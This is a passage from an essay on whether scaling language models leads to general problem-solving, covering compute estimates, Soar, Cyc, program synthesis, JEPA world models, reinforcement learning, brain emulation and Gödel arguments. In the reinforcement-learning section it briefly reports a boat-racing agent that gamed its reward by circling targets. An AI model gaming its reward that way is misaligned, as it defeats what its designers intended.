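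*Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares 64 training runs of different network designs, adds that a design may be able to represent a computation but learn it inefficiently or not at all. So training may not produce the right procedure even in a network big enough to hold it.

There is nevertheless good evidence that test scores rise with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, each tenfold increase in compute should raise the score by a constant amount, which averages about 0.39 across families. At that rate, compute alone would have had to increase about 500-fold to raise GPT-4's score to GPT-5's. The estimate ranges from 190-fold to 6,300-fold, depending on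 which family's rate is used. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a higher score on them does not show how well a model would do on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### A lifetime of brain compute

Moravec asked how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. People now often also ask whether AI systems have used as much computation in learning as a person's brain has by adulthood.

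In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17. At 10^15 operations a second, a computer would perform about 10^24 operations in thirty years. OpenAI and xAI have not published how many operations they used to train GPT-4 and Grok 4, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26.

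| Assumed speed of the brain, operations a second | Operations in 30 years | GPT-4's training, in such lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in such lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | one fifth | 5 |

Unless the highest estimates of the brain's computation are right, GPT-4 had enough computation to do everything that a thirty-year-old can do, and something else held it back. A sceptic could argue that the problem is software, because a system that has had twenty human lifetimes of computation and still falls short must be learning by a worse method. Someone who agrees with Moravec could answer that the hardware passed the threshold only recently, and that machines began to hold conversations and write programs at about the same time, much as he would have expected.

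The comparison cannot settle this, because it counts operations without accounting for what they do. The brain estimates describe a machine running a method as good as the brain's, which nobody has. They also leave out evolution, which gave the child's brain some built-in assumptions about the world (called priors), whereas a language model usually starts from random parameters. GPT-4 also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but, unlike a child, had no body to try things out with.

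### How much came from faster chips

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much less training compute a newer system needs to match an older one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years. For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, whereas under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

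More recent estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a high one, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a low one.

| Estimate | What the researchers held fixed | Yearly fall in the training needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
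| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | A test score that some model had already reached | 60-fold, or 16-fold by the median | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Capability, counting all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2's error in predicting text | 2.6-fold (700-fold in seven years) | None given |

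One reason for the spread is that companies rarely publish how much compute they used. As an extreme example, Epoch AI compares GPT-5 with Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply that methods improve about 240-million-fold a year.

The estimates also measure different things. Matching a level that others have already reached is easier than reaching it first, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs. One small model trained this way kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the cost of running models, rather than training them, about threefold a year. That is close to the table's estimate for 2024, but *The nature of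 LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against treating such similar numbers as confirmation of each other.

Progress can still be roughly divided between compute and methods. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year even if compute had stayed the same. On that estimate, methods account for slightly more than half the gain. But the range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so their true share could be under a fifth or above nine tenths.

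Faster chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a ten-millionfold increase over about a decade, during which Moore's law would have made chips only about 32 times more efficient. Most of the remaining 300,000-fold increase must have come from companies buying many more chips, choosing ones designed for the arithmetic used in training, and running them for longer. Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on the falling price of computation, and neither expected such high spending so soon.

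### Gains that appear only at scale

Dividing the credit this way assumes that compute and methods contribute separately. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models of two designs. The older was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The newer was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, as the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

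They extend these trends to about 10^22 operations, roughly where the trend for notable AI models stood in 2023, and estimate that methods had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. At small scale the improvement was less than 100-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the larger figure comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters, made less than a twofold difference each.

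This is a bold extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations and the conclusion is about runs roughly a hundred thousand times larger. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues had fitted similar formulas to published models and found that changes in the exponent had contributed almost nothing, but they did not have enough data to test for such changes. *Physics of Language Models* also reports differences between network designs that barely show up in small runs.

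Better data made a large difference too. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) combined model designs from different years with public text collections from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, newer text collections cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. These gains overlap, so together they cut it only about 15-fold. The training runs were small and the tests were easy. Patel and Han also think that compute savings understate what the newer designs achieved, because many of them kept very large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible to use the extra compute.

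### What people still had to invent

The sceptics were right that hardware needs software, and the learning method is software. No one could have predicted the Transformer's arrival in 2017 from trends in chip prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if researchers had kept to LSTMs, they would have needed several hundred times as much compute to match a typical notable language model of 2023.

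The sceptics overestimated how much software people would have to write, and how much they would have to understand first. Kassan imagined a line of code for every synapse, but a bare working version of a Transformer and its training procedure fits in a few hundred lines, and the researchers who wrote it had no detailed theory of human cognition. Allen and Greaves also denied that AI research was improving exponentially. It has been, if progress is measured by the compute needed for a given result, though Hernandez and Brown point out that such measures leave out the work of making a result possible for the first time. Allen and Greaves had that kind of progress in mind, and nobody has a good way to measure its rate.

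Their argument also treats hardware as plentiful and software as scarce, as if the two were separate, although fast machines help people find software. Researchers with slow machines may try a method and discard it because its value appears only in large training runs. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore slow the search for better methods.

People still prepare problems for machines. They choose and filter the text, decide which problems to train on, and write the programs that check the answers. This preparation is much more efficient than it was with GPS, because one set of choices now serves a very large number of tasks instead of one puzzle. It works least well where nobody can write a program to check the answer, as in Deutsch's example of explaining dark matter.

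## Rival research programmes and what each thinks is missing

Some AI researchers accept that general learning methods need a great deal of compute but doubt that larger language models will be enough. They work on at least five other programmes, some older than language models. Researchers in each programme have a different idea of what general problem-solving is, so they think different things are missing from a scaled-up language model.

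| Programme | What general problem-solving is | What a scaled language model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architectures and Cyc | Reasoning with explicit knowledge | A dependable reasoning mechanism, and knowledge that people can inspect |
| Program synthesis | Finding a short procedure that fits a few examples | A way to build a new procedure on the spot |
| World models | Predicting what actions will do, and planning with the predictions | A model of how the physical world changes |
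| Learning from experience | Finding out by trial what achieves a goal | Continual learning from the results of its own actions |
| Brain emulation | Whatever the human brain does | A design already known to work |

### Soar and getting stuck

Newell began Soar in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in response to the limits of GPS. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and mechanisms that stays the same for every task while the knowledge stored in it changes. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird wrote in *Soar* (1987) that they aimed for a structure that would let one system perform the full range of cognitive tasks.

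The manual for Soar explains the architecture with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Soar stores its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules, which it applies in a repeating cycle.

1. Rules that match the current situation propose operators. At the start there are six, since each block can go onto either of the other two.
2. Other rules compare the proposals and record preferences, such as that one move is better than another.
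3. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
4. Further rules apply that operator, and the cycle starts again.

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules do not determine what to do next. This can happen because no rule proposes an operator, the preferences do not favour one proposal over the rest, or no rule specifies how to apply the selected operator. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace in which it runs the same cycle to resolve the impasse.

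Suppose nobody has written rules for comparing the six moves. In the substate, Soar can try each move in its internal model of the blocks. After putting B on C, one more move completes the tower, whereas every other first move takes longer. Soar records a preference for putting B on C, which resolves the impasse, and deletes the substate. Then, in a process called chunking, it traces which features of the original situation the answer depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule. When a situation with those features comes up again, the rule supplies the preference at once, so Soar does not reach an impasse.

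Soar is also less likely than GPS to get lost in a subgoal. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) gives the example of a robot that is still deciding which of several blocks to move when somebody takes all but one away. Only one proposal is left, so the impasse disappears and Soar abandons its reasoning about it.

The largest Soar system, TacAir-Soar, had more than 8,000 rules and flew all the US military's tactical air missions in simulation in the 1990s. A later one, Rosie, is closer to a general problem-solver. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a person who explains them in simple English, including river crossings like those that Ernst and Newell gave to GPS. The teacher still has to supply the goal, the legal actions and the conditions for failure, but no longer has to program them.

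Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents, and gave it eight marks of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no", one of them for common sense. He added that a capability demonstrated on a few tasks may not extend to all tasks, so a harsher judge would change many "yes" marks to "partial". After forty years of work, he most misses the ability to "bootstrap", which means starting from the architecture and some innate knowledge and becoming capable across many tasks. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own.

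### Cyc and the general reasoner that nobody needed

The Cyc project aimed to give software common sense by having Lenat's team type in what everyone knows. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate that the work took 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. To find facts to add, the team looked for passages where an author had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns do not. The team would then make the fact as general as it could, for example that animals have heads, and translate it into formal logic.

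Cyc answers questions by deduction. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with its stored knowledge: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. The conclusion contradicts the assumption, so Cyc answers yes and can list every step. Each rule has exceptions, so the argument is strong but not a proof.

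A good general rule can replace a huge number of individual statements. It would take around a hundred million statements to record that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The team instead wrote one rule, that two groups in the biological classification do not overlap unless one contains the other.

Reasoning turned out to be harder to generalise than knowledge. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle draw any conclusion that followed from its assertions, but Cyc used it only when nothing faster worked. Lenat noticed that more than a million of these calls in a row had timed out. Around 2013 the team switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The useful work came from over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc is too slow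 at a new application, the team asks human experts what shortcut they use and often writes another reasoner. This looks more like a collection of narrow methods than a general ability, and it still relies on people to add new methods.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well Cyc works. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that Cyc's knowledge base is proprietary, and suggests this is one reason its approach never spread through AI research.

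### Program synthesis and a small puzzle

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests for AI systems, wants the machine to write the specialised procedures itself. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how many it already has. He prefers program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that meets a specification. The specification may consist of only two or three examples.

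In the puzzle below, R marks a red square, B a blue square and a dot an empty square. Two examples each show a grid before and after an unknown change, and the task is to make the same change to the test grid.

| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | R · · | · · B | R R · | · B B | R · · |
| Middle | R · · | · · B | · · · | · · · | · R · |
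| Bottom | R · · | · · B | · · · | · · · | · · · |

Suppose the system has four operations. It can mirror a grid left to right, flip it upside down, give it a half turn, or colour its red squares blue. It tries the shortest programs first. No single operation solves example 1, because none both moves the squares and changes their colour. Four of the sixteen two-step programs solve it. They combine recolouring with either the mirror or the half turn, in either order. A half turn would put the squares of example 2 in the bottom row, so only the two programs that use the mirror fit both examples. On the test grid, both produce blue squares at the top right and in the centre.

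A program that stored the two answers would also fit both examples, but it would be useless for the test grid. The search therefore favours short programs, which have little room to store answers. If a short program fits several examples, it has probably captured a rule.

With 100 operations there are ten billion possible five-step programs, so Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which operations look promising. If it could narrow the choice to five at each step, only 3,125 programs would remain, and the computer could test them all. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* describes the laboratory he founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to develop this approach.

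Program synthesis already works well in small domains. Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, writes a short text-editing program from one or two examples the user types of the result they want. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a more ambitious system. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

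The weak point is the list of operations. If the rule in the puzzle had been "colour the largest shape blue", the four operations above could not have expressed it, however long the search ran. Someone has to give the system a concept of a shape, or the system has to construct one. DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, partly addresses this by adding pieces that recur in its successful programs to its list of operations. A person still has to supply the first list, and DreamCoder has to solve some problems with that list before it can add to it.

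Ndea does not claim to be close to AGI. In a statement reproduced by the jobs site Zero G Talent, it compares program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning in about 2012, when neural networks first clearly won a major image-recognition contest. It also says that every leading AI laboratory has started to explore the technique, but that most consider it a small part of what AGI needs.

### World models and JEPA

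Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the main thing missing is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. For example, a person can foresee what will happen to a vase if they pull the tablecloth from under it. LeCun argues that text contains too little of this knowledge, and that machines should learn it mostly by watching.

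One way to learn from video is to predict the missing pixels, but much of a picture is unpredictable. Nobody can say exactly where each leaf of a tree will be in a second's time, and a model trained on pixels has to try. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the missing part instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. A network called the encoder turns each patch of video into a list of numbers, its representation. The training procedure hides some patches, and a second network, the predictor, has to guess their representations from those of the visible patches. The error is

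error = | P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

where x is the visible part of the video, y is the whole of it, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a running average of E's. The procedure counts the error only on the hidden patches.

If the encoder gave every patch the same representation, the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the procedure reduces the error by adjusting the encoder and predictor but never Ē directly, so the target changes only slowly.

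Assran and colleagues then trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robots, along with the robots' movements, to predict what a given movement would do. A robot arm uses this predictor to plan.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into representations.
2. The system considers various short sequences of movements and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
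3. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

This clearly derives from means-ends analysis, but training produced both the representation and the measure of distance, so nobody had to list or rank the differences.

With this method, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved unfamiliar objects, although the training data contained no video from those laboratories. That is impressive for so little robot data. But people had to give the planner pictures of the goal and subgoals, whereas Soar could create its own subgoals. Moving objects such as cups is also only a small part of the range of problems that people solve.

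LeCun's programme also benefits from scaling. Assran and colleagues used more videos, a larger network, longer training, and longer and sharper clips, and every change helped. Together the changes raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 4 percentage points, to 88.2 per cent. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that LeCun's approach differs from others in what the model predicts, and that an earlier JEPA system needed much less computation than rivals that reconstruct the missing parts of their input.

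In March 2026 LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion. Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, calls this the largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) on record in Europe. According to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*, AMI's first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors, and AMI expects commercial uses could take years. French Tech Journal's website about the company describes a small JEPA model, with about 15 million parameters, that plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models.

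### Do errors have to compound?

LeCun has another argument against language models, which does not depend on how much they know. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the answer, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a hundred steps all succeed 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand steps almost never do. LeCun concludes that this way of generating answers cannot work for long problems.

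The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent. They would not be if a system misunderstood the problem in one attempt out of a hundred and got every step of it wrong, but made no errors in the other ninety-nine. Its average error rate per step would still be 1 per cent, yet 99 per cent of its attempts would succeed, however long they were.

The other assumption is that nobody corrects errors. Suppose instead that each step brings some chance of noticing and repairing an existing error. The table shows how often the finished work is free of errors if each step on error-free work still has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong.

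| Chance of repair at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Even a modest chance of repairing each error stops the decline, because errors no longer pile up. A programmer who makes a mistake every few minutes can still finish a large program by testing it. Language models trained to reason at length can recheck a calculation, and a model that can run its own code can detect when the code fails. But this works only for errors that the system can detect and undo, and it cannot undo some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

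Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's own approach, because the robot's predictor uses each prediction to make the next one. It needs the same remedy, so the robot keeps these errors in check by observing the scene again and making a new plan after every movement.

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The middle column below comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, except for the last figure, which is from May 2026. The right-hand column converts each length into a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, using an approach similar to LeCun's formula.

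| Model | Task length at 50% success | Implied risk of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 60 minutes | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 320 minutes | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | at most 0.07% |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Neither caveat changes the upward trend. The length of task a model can manage grew at least 70-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although both models write one token at a time.

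The formula may still describe how a given model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted METR's earlier data fairly well. But the results contradict the claim that this risk must stay too high for long tasks. A model may write a hundred thousand tokens during a long task, and if a single bad token ruined the task, the model could succeed half the time only if fewer than seven tokens in a million were bad. Models probably make many more mistakes than that and recover from most of them. However, METR's tasks make recovery easier because software can be run and tested. A 50 per cent success rate would also be poor for most jobs.

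### Learning from experience

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, does not think language models fulfil it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on Google DeepMind's Go programs, argue that a system trained on human text is limited by what people already know. They want agents that keep learning over long periods from the results of their actions, with goals based on measurable outcomes in the world rather than a person's opinion of an answer. Sutton said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.

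The basic method is reinforcement learning, and Sutton helped develop its central idea. An agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation. Suppose it expects 10 points from its present situation, then acts, receives 2 points, and reaches a situation from which it expects 12. The total is 14, so the first estimate was 4 too low. The agent raises that estimate by a fraction of the difference, say a tenth, to 10.4. Over many repetitions, a distant success raises the estimates for earlier and earlier situations, and the agent learns to favour the early choices that led to it.

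The great successes are in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver and his colleagues published in 2017, started with the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own trained network.

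Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs that people had written and produced a hundred million more by attempting proofs and checking them. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though people first had to translate the problems into the formal language.

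Outside games and mathematics, experience is slow to gather and success is hard to measure. A program can play millions of games of Go in days, but nobody can try millions of cancer treatments. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could build its reward from many signals. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and change the mix if the user is dissatisfied. An agent may still find a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

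A more basic difficulty with lifelong learning is that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton's group trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. Their accuracy fell from 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth, about the same as a much simpler network's. In 2024 the group reported that resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevents this loss, so the problem may be solvable, though image recognition is much easier than learning from a lifetime of varied experience.

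This programme is now the hardest of the five to distinguish from scaling, because the companies that make language models also train them by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks. Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company that prioritises learning from experience. His programme still differs from scaling in that it aims for systems that learn continually, in the world, and with much less reliance on human text.

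### Copying the brain

Brain emulation does not require anyone to say what general problem-solving is. If the brain solves problems by a physical process, a sufficiently faithful copy of that process should solve them too. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person's style well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it did not.

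Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They trace every neuron and connection in the images to make a wiring map, called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

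| Animal | Wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps, following a first one in 1986 | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of the adult brain | Predict how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, checking of the tracing under way | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
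| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Simulate pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Run simplified networks of nearly human size to show that it is feasible |

The whole-brain models of the fruit fly are the best result so far, but the roundworm is the best evidence of how much a wiring map leaves out. The roundworm has only 302 neurons and its wiring has been known for forty years, yet no model of it, or of any other animal, scores well on all ten dimensions that Zanichelli and colleagues assessed. A map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly, or how chemical signals such as hormones change their behaviour. Researchers rarely have a map and recordings from the same animal, and nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling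 each neuron apart. Allen and Greaves made much the same objection with their example of the bird, and it has held up so far.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 10^14 operations a second, which a single modern AI chip can manage, but also one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip has. The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm to about $100 for the zebrafish, but even at that price a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost more than $8 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem, and recommend that they simulate a small animal accurately first, to learn which biological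 details matter.

### What the programmes borrow from one another

Most of these programmes now use neural networks, and several use language models to supply what they lacked. Soar lacks common sense, so in *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, it queries a language model whenever it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so Soar does not need to repeat the query. The risk is that a mistake by the language model would also become a rule, with no reasoning behind it to check, whereas Soar can trace the reasoning behind the rules it normally learns.

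Others use the language model before Soar starts. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses one to write Soar's rules from a description in ordinary language, with the water-jug puzzle as an example. This automates some of the work that Ernst and Newell did by hand. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes using a language model to translate a person's instructions into symbols for a Soar robot and to supply general knowledge, though little of this integration existed when the paper appeared.

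Developers of language agents can also borrow ideas from cognitive architectures. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of what the two fields share, describes how Soar records the type of each impasse and gives it a separate workspace. A language model has no built-in mechanism for handling impasses, but developers can add one to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Lenat and Marcus wanted to pair Cyc with a language model so that each could check the other. They would treat the language model's claims as suspect if no logical argument supported them, and Cyc's conclusions as suspect if nothing like them had appeared in human writing.

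In program synthesis, language models now do much of the guessing. *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), a tutorial at the programming languages conference POPL, describes them as a powerful but opaque new engine for generating code, in a field that had often put guarantees of correctness ahead of scale. AlphaProof used a pretrained language model to suggest steps and a proof checker to reject bad ones. Assran and colleagues connected their video model to a language model, which could then answer questions about what happens in a film. Even brain mapping depends on neural networks, which trace neurons through the slices and have greatly reduced the corrections people must make by hand.

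## The view that no program can do it

All five programmes assume that some program could solve problems as people do. The usual reason is that brains do it and brains are physical objects. Several philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists argue that no program could, or that nobody could find one in a realistic amount of time.

### The argument from a simulated brain

David Deutsch based his confidence in AGI on what the laws of physics let a computer emulate. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes a similar argument more carefully.

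1. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulated brain would be an AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
4. So there will be such an AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports the first premise by pointing out that every other organ appears to be a machine, and the second by claiming that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The third premise requires only approximate patterns of behaviour, so an emulated novelist's next book could differ from the original's, as long as the original might have written it.

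The second premise is the easiest to doubt. The brain might depend on a physical process that no computer can calculate, although nobody has found one. Or the calculation might be possible but take far too long. An exact simulation of quantum particles on an ordinary computer generally needs twice as many numbers for each particle added, even if each particle has only two states. Three hundred particles would need about 10^90 numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Researchers who want to emulate brains therefore hope that a much coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, will be enough.

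So the argument gives good reason to think that a suitable program exists, but no reason to think that anyone can find it or run it in practice. "No program can do it" can mean at least three things, and the arguments below are easier to judge if these meanings are kept separate.

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No program can do it, even with unlimited time and memory | Deciding for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem) |
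| Intractable in the worst case | No program can do every instance in a realistic time, though many instances may be easy | Finding the shortest round trip through any given set of cities |
| Hard in practice | Nobody yet knows how to do it at a bearable cost | Emulating a mouse's brain |

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer that performs a billion steps a second 40 trillion years. The round-trip problem is probably intractable, since nobody has found a method that is fast for every set of cities and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. William Cook and colleagues have nevertheless proved which route is shortest for one set of 85,900 points.

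### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no program can reproduce human reasoning, even in principle, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later argued the same. Both relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a machine could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

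Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, that proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. This amounts to proving the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

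Lucas and Penrose use the theorem roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some program generates all the mathematical truths that a certain mathematician could ever come to see.
2. The program's output is that of a formal system F, which has a Gödel sentence G.
3. F cannot prove G, if F is consistent.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can see a truth that the program cannot generate, which contradicts the first step.

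The fourth step does not follow from Gödel's reasoning, which shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too. To see that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and by hypothesis F is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. People are poor judges of consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years choosing axioms for arithmetic that he thought safe, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Also, nobody has seen a program equivalent to a whole mathematician. It would probably be enormous, and its Gödel sentence might be too long for the mathematician to read.

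Penrose tried to avoid this difficulty in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians need not inspect their own program, because they already know that their methods, used carefully, lead only to truths. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mathematician is a machine. A simplified version of his point uses the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". Suppose I know that I am certain only of truths. If I became certain of the sentence, it would have to be true, and then I would not be certain of it. So I will never be certain of it. But that is the sentence itself, so by proving it I have become certain of it, which is a contradiction.

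People also have blind spots like those of formal systems. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this does not show that they reason in a way Lucas never could. Similarly, a second program with G among its axioms can prove G, though it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

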